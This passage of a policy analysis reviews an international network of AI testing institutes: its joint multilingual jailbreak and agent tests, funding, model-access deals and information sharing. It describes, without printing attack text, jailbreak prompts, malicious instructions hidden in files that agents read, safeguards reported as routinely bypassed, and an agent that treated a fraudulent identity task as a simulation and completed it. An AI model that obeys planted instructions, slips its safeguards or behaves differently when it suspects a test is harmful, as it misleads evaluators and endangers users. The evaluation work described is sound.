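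The most promising connection to binding rules is in a footnote, where the members point out that the EU's code of practice already requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and to be valid both within the test and in the real world. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer could therefore follow the network's guide to satisfy the EU, and the AI Office could accept this as evidence of a sound evaluation. If the office did so regularly, the guide would have some regulatory force in Europe, though the other nine members would still be free to ignore it.

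## What the joint testing exercises did and found

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the network's members published the results of three joint testing exercises. The exercises could be research or an early form of regulation, depending on how the results were used.

| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
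| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two in each half, all anonymous |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, a test of language abilities | 699 prompts about crime, privacy and other harms, plus two sets of hacking tests | 156 tasks about leaks and fraud, plus 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | Up to 14 | 10 | 9 |

### A maths score that rose by six points

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, so that members would have results to discuss at their first meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions). GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions that the passage doesn't answer, to test whether a model makes answers up. MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. The network's *Improving International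 Testing of Foundation Models* says the members knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to tell good models apart. They used them anyway because they wanted to practise testing together more than to learn anything new about Llama.

GSM8K produced the most instructive result. All three institutes showed the model eight solved problems before each new one and had it reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, so the institutes exchanged code and read the model's answers together to find the cause. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their programs extracted the final number from the model's text in different ways. A model that reaches its length limit halfway through a calculation never gets to its answer. A program that accepts only a number on the last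 line may mark "42 apples" as wrong when the correct answer is 42.

Once the institutes had aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American score of 96.4%. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems. If Singapore used all of them, it counted about 133 mistakes the first time and about 50 the second. The model was the same throughout, so more than 60% of the original mistakes came from the way Singapore had run the test. Britain's score of 94.8% stayed 1.6 points below the American one, a gap that the published margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points do not easily explain.

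On SQuAD2.0 the institutes used different prompts to see how much this mattered. They measured the model's answers with an F1 score, which gives partial credit. If the correct answer is "Pierre and Marie Curie" and the model answers "Marie Curie", its precision is 1 because all of its words are right, but its recall is 0.5 because it gave only half of the correct words. The F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

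| Institute | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5% |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7% |

The Americans had spent extra time improving their prompts, so their score is probably closer to the best the model can do, while the British score may be closer to what a casual user would get. With no bug to fix, the members discussed the trade-offs and reported the range of scores without making one method the standard.

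Only the American institute ran MMMLU. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written all its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers to test other languages fairly, and the next exercise focused on languages.

### Safeguards in ten languages

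The second exercise asked whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how nine members went about it:

1. They took 699 prompts from three public datasets. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules, and 148 concerned privacy. There were 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless.
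2. Members translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, often by machine at first, and native speakers checked the results. This produced over 6,000 new prompts, although some languages got only part of the set.
3. Singapore put the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in all ten languages. Japan also ran the Japanese tests itself, and Australia the Mandarin ones.
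4. A third AI model graded each response as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal. Researchers call this method "LLM-as-a-judge".
5. People who knew the language graded the same responses. When they disagreed with the AI judge, their grade counted.

Translation was difficult. Canada's team found that translation software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of the text. A prompt can also stop testing what it was meant to test when it is used in another country. One prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The Canadian graders were applying Canadian law, under which the request was harmless.

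Vij and colleagues call the two models A and B without saying which is which. On average, 85.1% of Model A's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of Model B's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. But on privacy, Model B's share of acceptable responses was about 14 points lower in English than in its best other language.

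Human graders disagreed with the AI judge on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was between 6% and 9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages. They disagreed most often because a model began with a warning but then gave harmful help. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, a model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what kind of hair sample the test needs. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human grader thought it encouraged the test. In Japanese, the disagreement rate was larger than the differences between languages that members were trying to measure, so an institute that relied on the AI judge alone could not have trusted its comparison.

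Vij and colleagues warn that the results are only indicative. They tested two models and reported one run per language. Most languages had few human graders, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same response again. The testers also put each jailbreak in the same message as the instructions it was meant to override, which made it less clear which instructions the model should follow.

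Britain led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large. One was Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 difficult security puzzles, which the British institute ran ten times each in English and Korean, for 800 attempts. The other was an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, also run ten times. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives these numbers but no success rates. It also mentions input and analysis from the United States, so the country was involved in the second exercise even though it is not among the nine participants in the language tests.

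### Agents with access to email and money

The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan a series of steps and use tools such as email or a web browser to complete a task. It was the largest so far, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its team tested two models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller one with open weights (Model B), on the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The tools were simulated, so an agent that tried to steal money could not take any real money.

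Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, sorted the tasks by where the danger came from:

| Situation | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants something harmful | Finding a fake passport | The agent refuses |
| The user's request is harmless, but something the agent reads contains a malicious instruction | A file that tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | The agent does not follow the malicious instruction |
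| The user's request is harmless but easy to carry out unsafely | Posting tweets from a file when one contains a password | The agent leaves out the password or asks the user what to do |

Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the second exercise, which used different models and tasks, the best category reached about 99%.

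These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent usually also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. The Canadian team found the opposite effect in Farsi, where incompetence sometimes made agents look safer. Model B resisted malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text better than those in English, apparently because it was worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

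With only 156 tasks, chance also affects the results considerably. Model A passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of almost 10 points. The 95% margin of error is about 8 points on each figure and about 11 on the difference, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The gap may be real, but the exercise was too small to establish it. Seah and colleagues gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

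Some agents identified the situation as artificial. In one task, the user asked an agent to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number. The agent did so, but described the task as an exercise and advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It is unclear what it would have done with a real application form.

This time two AI judges graded the agents. To avoid influencing the human graders, members left the judges' verdicts off the graders' main worksheet, though the graders could still refer to them. One judge disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of tasks on average, and the other on about 28%. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they treated a user's request to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one as harmless. But the human graders also disagreed with each other, such as over whether an agent may send someone's personal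 data to a doctor without removing the name. Members had not settled enough of these cases before they started.

France and South Korea also ran their own variations. The French team rewrote the judge's instructions because the original ones included a step to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. The South Korean team compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones generally passed more often. The exception was one large model that did worse than its smaller version on fraud, possibly because of grading mistakes.

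### Hacking tests under different settings

The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity half of the exercise. They gave two more anonymous models with open weights, E and F, the 40 Cybench puzzles and 79 easier ones from a benchmark called Intercode. In each puzzle, the agent has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. The testers wanted to know how much the result depended on their own choices, so they changed one setting at a time:

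| Setting | What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F changed little |
| Number of attempts | Up to 10 per puzzle | Results became steadier up to about five attempts |
| Token limit | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Instructions | Two versions that encouraged more explicit reasoning | No significant effect |
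| Tools | Removed the Python tool or the command-line tools | Slightly worse results, as agents usually found a way around |

A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. Temperature controls how random that pick is. At a higher temperature, the model picks unlikely tokens more often, which can help an agent find an unusual solution or lead it off task. On Intercode, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions at a temperature of 1.15 as at 0.55, but its average score was about 39% lower.

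A token limit caps how much an agent can read and write before it has to stop. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but when the testers doubled the limit, it mostly repeated itself for longer. Model F more often gave up early.

Scores also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on only some of its ten attempts, so its score would be much higher if testers gave full credit for one correct attempt than if they averaged all ten. The choice of benchmark affected scores more than any of the settings did. In the runs used to compare instructions, Model E solved about 68% of Intercode but only about 11% of Cybench.

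Faults in the tests also lowered some scores. The testers searched the records of failed Intercode attempts for signs of problems with the test computer, such as missing files or no internet connection, and found them in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle's instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. A better agent might have worked around such problems, but the published success rates probably still understate what the models could do.

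Seah and colleagues also misreported the temperature results. Their detailed analysis shows that Model E got worse as the temperature rose, but their list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both give this result for Model F. The mistake did little harm because nobody outside the exercise knew which models these were, but it would have been serious in a test that decided whether a company could sell its product.

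The cybersecurity tests covered only two models and a few variations of the instructions and tools, partly because the agents took so long to finish. The testers used AI to search for patterns in the agents' records, which misses some problems and reports others that are not there.

### The missing American name

Seah and colleagues list nine participants in the third exercise, every member of the network except the United States, which had helped to lead the pilot. Neither they nor UK AISI explains why the United States is not on the list.

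The United States contributed indirectly, because the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written. This might explain why Japan AISI wrote that ten countries took part, and why Singapore's institute later referred to joint testing with nine *other* members, which would include the Americans. Both may instead have been counting the whole network. The United States remained in the network, and CAISI (2026) reported that it hosted the members' next meeting in San Diego that December.

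### A sequel with two members

The network does not seem to have run a fourth joint exercise. Japan AISI's *活動(International)*, a list of the institute's international activities up to May 2026, does not include one. Britain's AI Security Institute did not mention one when it described the members' meeting in July 2026. It expected members to agree on further best practices instead.

Singapore and South Korea ran a smaller exercise of their own, reported in January 2026. They had noticed in the third exercise that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when not under attack, so they designed routine office tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or processing a refund. According to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), each institute ran three models through 11 tasks ten times each, for 660 runs in total. An AI judge answered 5 to 15 yes-or-no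 questions about each task, such as whether the agent had put a password-like key in an email.

The two institutes used the same tasks but built their test systems separately. Their results were far apart:

| Model | Fully correct and safe, Singapore | Fully correct and safe, South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A (large, closed) | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| B (large, open weights) | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| C (small, open weights) | 2.1% | 0% |

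Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but Singapore's figure for the best model was almost five times South Korea's. Singapore AISI attributed the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software that connects a model to its tools. One difference was how the agent talked to the user, who was played by another AI model. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that the agent in the Korean system had to decide to ask the user a question, much as it would decide to use a tool, whereas in Singapore's system the agent and the user took turns.

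The institutes also found that an agent can appear safe because it does too little of the task to cause harm. Model C met 7% of the Korean criteria for doing the job correctly but 60% of those for handling data safely. It rarely got far enough to leak anything, so 82% of the safety questions did not apply and the 60% was based on 47 answers. The two institutes therefore reported how many questions had not applied, which was an improvement on the single pass rate of the third exercise.

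This was the closest the members came to checking one another as measurement laboratories do, because two institutes ran the same tests independently and published both results. Metrologists would want to find out exactly why the results differed and bring them into agreement. Baek and colleagues instead kept the differences in set-up as part of the design, to see how agents handled the same problem under different conditions. They can show that the set-up matters a great deal, but they cannot tell which of the two figures better describes the model.

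### What anyone did with the results

The exercises were joint research into how to test AI. There is no public evidence that any government used them to approve, restrict or withdraw a model. Most of the models the members chose to test were already available to download, so it was too late to stop their release. In the second exercise, the members told readers not to take the results as a sign of whether a system was safe to release. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim of the third exercise as better testing methods, "not ranking models".

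Keeping the models anonymous also made the results almost impossible to use for regulation, since a regulator would normally have to name the product. Model B failed about three-quarters of the tasks on leaks and fraud, but a regulator or customer who read this could not tell which company to ask about it. Anonymity was reasonable for research because it let members discuss their own mistakes without damaging a company's reputation.

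No developer had to change anything as a result of the exercises. Vij and colleagues suggested, among other things, that developers train and test models on material originally written in languages other than English. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, cites the Singapore-led tests in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as evidence that safety training can weaken outside English. Its members may act on this, but would do so voluntarily.

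The second exercise included something a little like mutual recognition. Singapore generated nearly all the responses in the language tests, and most of the other members graded them without repeating the tests, so they evidently trusted Singapore to run a test properly. But scientists normally divide up experiments this way, and no member is known to have used a Singaporean result in place of a test it would otherwise have run for its own government. The next exercise also suggests that mutual recognition of agent tests would be premature. If South Korea had accepted Singapore's result for Model A, it would have relied on a figure of 39% when its own test gave 8%.

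The members also did not develop new ways to make models safer, which was a large part of what Ho and colleagues wanted from an AI Safety Project. The closest they came was a side experiment in which the Canadian team used an existing filter, Granite Guardian, to screen the Farsi prompts before they reached an agent. It flagged all of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of those on sensitive information. Many of the prompts about sensitive information were harmless requests, so a filter that flags nearly all of them would also block a lot of legitimate work.

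The members produced useful research materials, including thousands of translated prompts that anyone can use through Moonshot, Singapore's testing software. They also learned from one exercise to the next. After the pilot, they agreed on prompts and software for the hacking tests in advance, which saved time later. After the second exercise, they added another AI judge and took the judges' grades off the human graders' main worksheet. This continuity gives some support to the view that the network is a joint research project, though it concerned testing methods and did not amount to a multi-year research programme.

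The exercises are only loosely linked to the network's written advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide that members completed in July 2026, cites none of the three exercises and leaves out tests of safeguards and agents, the main subjects of the second and third. Some of its advice does match what members had learned, such as checking an AI judge against human graders and starting with small trial runs. It also recommends writing down and approving an experiment's plan before starting, an idea that came up in the pilot. However, these recommendations are common in the field, and members could have taken them from elsewhere.

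The exercises may have contributed most directly to regulation by giving the EU's AI Office experience. The office was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), about a year before the Commission could start using its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The office's staff can apply what they learned when they have to evaluate a company's model under the AI Act. They would then be acting under European law, and the exercises would not oblige them to use the network's methods.

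## Whether members share money, staff and access to AI models

The network's members share very few of the resources that a joint research project needs. Each government pays for its own institute, and the companies that build the leading models make agreements with individual governments or private evaluators. The best example of joint funding, the British-led Alignment Project, operates outside the network and includes only three of its ten members.

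### Separate budgets and staff

The British institute had £66 million in the financial year 2025–26 and was due to receive £60 million a year from then until 2029–30, according to plans by DSIT, the science department that ran it at the time. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The American administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026).

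Japan is trying to catch up with Britain. In a plan for strengthening its institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), Japan's Cabinet Office admitted that the institute lacked the people and equipment to evaluate models itself, and had mostly produced guides for companies. The government had already set aside ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget to strengthen it, 23 times the ¥380 million of the year before. The prime minister wants it to have 200 staff.

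| | United Kingdom | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £60 million a year, plus the new £120 million | ¥8.8 billion (about £44 million) in one supplementary budget | $11 million (about £8 million) a year |
| Staff | More than 200 in September 2025 | 31, including some shared with other Japanese bodies | About 30 in 2024 |
| Staff target | 300 | 200 | 80 |

The staff figures come from Japan's Cabinet Office. The American one is old, and other counts from 2024 are lower.

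There is no sign that any of this money goes into a common fund. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), by Japan's economy ministry, METI, traces the money for new testing tools from the Cabinet Office through the ministry to the agency that houses the institute, and then to private contractors. The ministry treated the network's meetings as a way to learn about security problems with AI agents. The proposed funding increase for CAISI likewise has national aims, including American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

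The members do not seem to share staff either. Under Japan's plan, the country's own ministries would lend its institute 13 officials, one of whom would deal with foreign institutes. A joint project would need people to move between countries, or at least to work under a common director.

Members do share some tools and data. DSIT described Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, as an international reference point. Japan's institute has given other countries datasets for testing models in Japanese, made by the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. Sharing saves other institutes work, which partly fulfils CSIS's hope that members would achieve economies of scale by avoiding duplicate research. But anyone can download Inspect, so it is not really a resource of the network. Britain pays for it and other countries use it for free, which fixed contributions to a joint project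 are supposed to prevent. Britain may not mind, since it benefits if other institutes adopt its methods.

### What became of the $11 million

The closest the network came to a common research budget was the "more than $11 million" announced at its launch for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video made by AI. The members had outlined a joint research agenda on the subject. NIST listed six pledges in response to it:

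| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| USAID, the American foreign aid agency | $3.8 million in one fiscal year |
| South Korea, through its institute's programme | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| Australia, through its national science agency CSIRO | A$2.2 million ($1.42 million) a year |
| AI Safety Fund, financed by AI developers and philanthropists | $1 million |
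| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The pledges add up to about $16.7 million counting all four years of South Korea's money, and $11.3 million counting only the first, so the headline figure was probably a first-year total. The donors supported a common agenda, but each decided what to pay for, and the money was never in a single fund.

The American pledge of $3.8 million made up a third of the $11.3 million. USAID intended it for safe and responsible AI in the countries where it worked, including research on the risks of synthetic content. By March 2025 the Trump administration had eliminated some 5,200 of USAID's 6,200 programmes, according to ABC News' *Secretary of State Rubio says purge of USAID programs complete*, and in July the agency stopped running foreign aid. The cancelled work included several AI projects, as Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk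 in USAID Tear-Down*. One was a programme with Mozilla to teach responsible computing in Kenya, which is a member of the network, and in other countries. It is unclear whether USAID had spent any of the $3.8 million by July, but most of it probably never reached researchers.

The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on synthetic content, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents. It later awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The recipients include Apollo Research, for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the California Institute of Technology, for detecting biological threats. Most of the project titles clearly belong to the last three subjects, and none mentions synthetic content. A project may cover synthetic content without naming it in the title, but these grants are poor evidence that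 the fund kept its promise of $1 million for the network's agenda.

The other pledges are harder to trace to particular researchers. South Korea and Australia planned to spend theirs through their own institutions, so that money may have paid for useful research that no other member had a say in.

The members produced the agenda jointly. Australia and Canada led the work on a fuller version, which the network published in 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The members could agree on which questions needed research, but they had no common budget to pay for it. When the largest first-year contribution disappeared, no council could move money from another topic or ask the remaining members to pay more.

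### Developers make agreements with single governments

Access to models is at least as important as money, because private companies own the most advanced ones. CSIS reported that the director of the American institute said in 2024 that all the leading developers had committed to working with it on tests. Japan's Cabinet Office lists agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the American institute, now called CAISI, evaluate models before release. Britain also has access agreements with the major developers, and its institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by 2026, according to DSIT. The UK AI Security Institute has also announced that it signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

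These agreements let the institutes look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards while a company can still fix them, and work with developers on improvements. The agreements do not give the other eight members the same access. The UK AI Security Institute says it informs allied governments about new capabilities and risks, so a Canadian or French official may hear what the British testers concluded. But researchers who have only the conclusion cannot rerun the test, try other prompts or look for problems the British testers did not consider.

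Japan has responded by seeking its own agreements with AI companies. In October 2025 its institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on exchanging information about evaluations, developing tests and discussing where the technology is going. The memorandum's main items do not include early access to models. A committee of Japan's governing party has urged the institute to sign more agreements and become a body that developers around the world ask to test their models before release. If the network could give its members early access to models, Japan would have less reason to negotiate with each company separately.

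Companies also give other resources to individual governments. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). That is more than three times the annual budget planned for Britain's AI institute.

### Tests by two members at a time

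In late 2024, the American and British institutes went further than the rest of the network by jointly testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the public could use either model. They found that people could "routinely" get around Claude's built-in safeguards, according to an anonymous article, *Global Alliance Forms to Address AI Safety and National Security Risks*. This access was more useful than that in the network's own joint exercises, which mostly used models that anyone could download.

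The two governments had signed a memorandum in April 2024 to work closely together, seven months before the network first met. Both institutes were already working with the developers, so neither had to persuade a company to admit a foreign government it had no relationship with. The tests are good evidence that two trusted partners can do joint research on unreleased models, but much weaker evidence about what ten members could do.

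It is not clear how often the two institutes have repeated this. In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office still listed joint tests with the Americans among the British institute's activities, but named no recent one. Members have also cooperated in pairs in other ways. In January 2026 the US State Department organised a four-day exchange at the South Korean institute on how AI affects chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. About 30 Korean researchers met 11 Americans, including staff from CAISI and two national laboratories, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). They discussed the risks in detail, especially biological ones, but did not test an unreleased model.

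Partnerships between two governments are easier to form than a project of ten members. Two governments can check each other's security and agree on who may see what. Each additional member brings its own secrecy laws and more people who could leak something.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 developers gave some private organisations closer access than the network has ever had. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on agreed subjects and publishes its own findings, though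 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

An evaluator inside a company can, in principle, learn things that a test of the finished model would miss, such as how staff use the model internally or whether they ignore a warning. But Brookings warned in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) that access alone does not guarantee useful findings. Evaluators still need to ask good questions and have enough freedom to publish unfavorable findings.

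Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank cannot send its examiners away, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. The companies gave this role to private organisations rather than to an international team from the network. A small non-profit is probably easier to admit, because only six people have to keep the information secret and no foreign government is involved that might want it for its own AI industry.

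### What Britain and the United States could share

The British and American institutes have to decide how much of what they learn to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) gives reasons for and against sharing. One benefit it lists is agreement about risks and methods, which would spare companies conflicting demands and make it harder for them to move to the country with the weakest standards. Sharing would also build trust by showing other countries that the two governments with the best access were taking the dangers seriously. The other institutes could also contribute more if they did not have to repeat work.

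One risk is that companies would stop cooperating if an institute passed on their secrets, which matters a great deal while testing is voluntary. The other main risk is a leak that helps a rival state or a criminal. Even safety research can be dangerous if leaked, because a method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon may also be a way to get that help.

Thurnherr's procedure starts with information that would be useful to share. The institute then considers whether sharing it could cost it the trust of companies, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If the answer to both is no, it should share the information with the whole network. If either answer is yes, it should not do so for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Cases with an unclear answer need individual decisions. This produces three groups:

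| Group | What it contains |
|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area" | Early research results, forecasts of capabilities, detailed test methods, results of tests once the model is on the market |
| "High trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, detailed reports of cyber-attacks on developers |

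Suppose the British institute finds that an unreleased model gives real help with growing a dangerous virus. It could tell the network which software it used and how it defines "real help", but it would have to think carefully before sharing the prompts that produced the answers. It should not share the result with all ten members until the company has released the model, although it might tell the American institute.

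Thurnherr is one researcher and acknowledges that these judgements could change, for example if Britain or the United States forced companies to provide information. The categories are also broad, and a short summary of a test may be harmless even when the full record is not. Still, the members' behaviour fits the scheme rather well. As a group, they have shared software, advice on methods and tests of available models, but only the two institutes with the best access took part in the joint tests before release.

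If members go on like this, it will be hard for the network to become a joint research project on the most advanced models. Researchers in such a project would constantly need access to the models they study and details of the experiments they want to build on. They could still do a lot with models that anyone can download, which in 2026 were only months behind the best closed ones.

Sharing everything would also have a scientific drawback. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which all the institutes depend on the same methods and make the same mistakes. South Korea's test of AI agents in 2026 was informative because its researchers had built their own system and got a very different result from Singapore's. A good joint project would have to deliberately fund some duplicate work.

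### The Alignment Project

Britain has organised a larger programme of joint safety research outside the network. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million and several partners, including Canada's institute. The project funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. By February 2026 its funding had grown to £27 million, and the UK institute had announced the first 60 grants. They went to projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

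The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 partners from government, industry and philanthropy. They include the British, Canadian and Australian institutes, two British public research funders, and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. The others include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and several foundations and investors. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the project's total funding.

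Researchers apply with their own ideas and can receive between £50,000 and £1 million, with an average of about £450,000. They may also get computing power, credits for using companies' models, and advice from the British institute's alignment team. Private investors can put money into commercial uses of the research. The UK government says the project is guided by an advisory board that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

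In several ways, this arrangement resembles the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed more than the network does. The partners contribute money to a common purpose, and companies and civil society take part. The researchers look for ways to make AI safer, whereas the network has concentrated on measuring how safe it is. Kaushik and Korda's objection to a single large programme is less serious here because the subject is broad enough for people with competing ideas to work on it.

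The Project is still more of a research fund than a joint laboratory. Grant holders work for their own institutions on projects they designed, and nobody assigns them parts of a common experiment. The money is not completely pooled either. Canada supported four projects through its own institute's research programme at CIFAR, with $165,000 each for one year and the possibility of a second (CIFAR, 2026). Most of the grants are small by the standards of CERN or ITER, and the Project does not give researchers a general right to study unreleased models.

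The fund's future is also uncertain. In February 2026 the organisers expected a second round of grants later that year, but the project's website later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. A single round could still produce good research without making the fund a lasting institution.

Through the Alignment Project, governments combined public and company money for AI safety within a year of the network's first meeting, which also weakens one excuse for the network's lack of a research budget. But the project is separate from the network, and seven of the network's members are not partners in it. A separate scheme made sense for Britain, which could bring in companies and choose projects without first getting ten governments to agree.

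### Which of the 2023 obstacles proved real

Ho and colleagues foresaw two obstacles to a joint project: companies might refuse access to their models, and the project might draw safety researchers away from those companies. The first obstacle has arisen in a milder form. Developers have been fairly willing to give access to outsiders they trust, but it is difficult to extend that access from one government or a few vetted people to a large international group.

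This does not prove that companies would turn the network down. There is no public record of its members asking for joint access and being refused. The British and American institutes may prefer to keep an advantage that makes them important to the others, and some members may not have enough staff to use early access. Three or four institutes could help settle the matter by asking one developer to let them test the same unreleased model under common security rules.

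There is little evidence for the second obstacle. The British government's institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the network employs no researchers of its own, and most of the institutes are too small to take many from industry. The concern in Japan is instead that the institute will struggle to attract specialists, so the governing party's committee wants it to be able to pay more than normal civil service salaries. The Alignment Project lets researchers stay at their own institutions, and METR's six evaluators do part of their work inside a company.

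## The renaming of institutes in 2025 and the network's political support

In the first half of 2025 the British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names, and in December the network did the same. Some observers concluded that governments were giving up on AI safety as a shared aim. Others thought the new names just described what the institutes already did. The disagreement matters for the network's future because neither a regulatory network nor a joint laboratory lasts long once its governments lose interest.

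### Three new names

| Date | Old name | New name | Official reason | Change of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | To reflect its focus on serious risks to security | A new team on criminal misuse, and no focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | To free innovators from "censorship and regulations" | More work on foreign AI systems, and resistance to foreign regulation |
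| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | To reflect long-term priorities and the pace of AI development | A greater focus on measurement |

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the first renaming at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks he meant. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and most of it stayed the same.

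"Security" covered more than protection against criminals and hostile states. In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, Kyle said the government also had to consider risks "from the models themselves". Many safety researchers worry most about this kind of risk, in which an AI system could do serious harm without anyone intending it.

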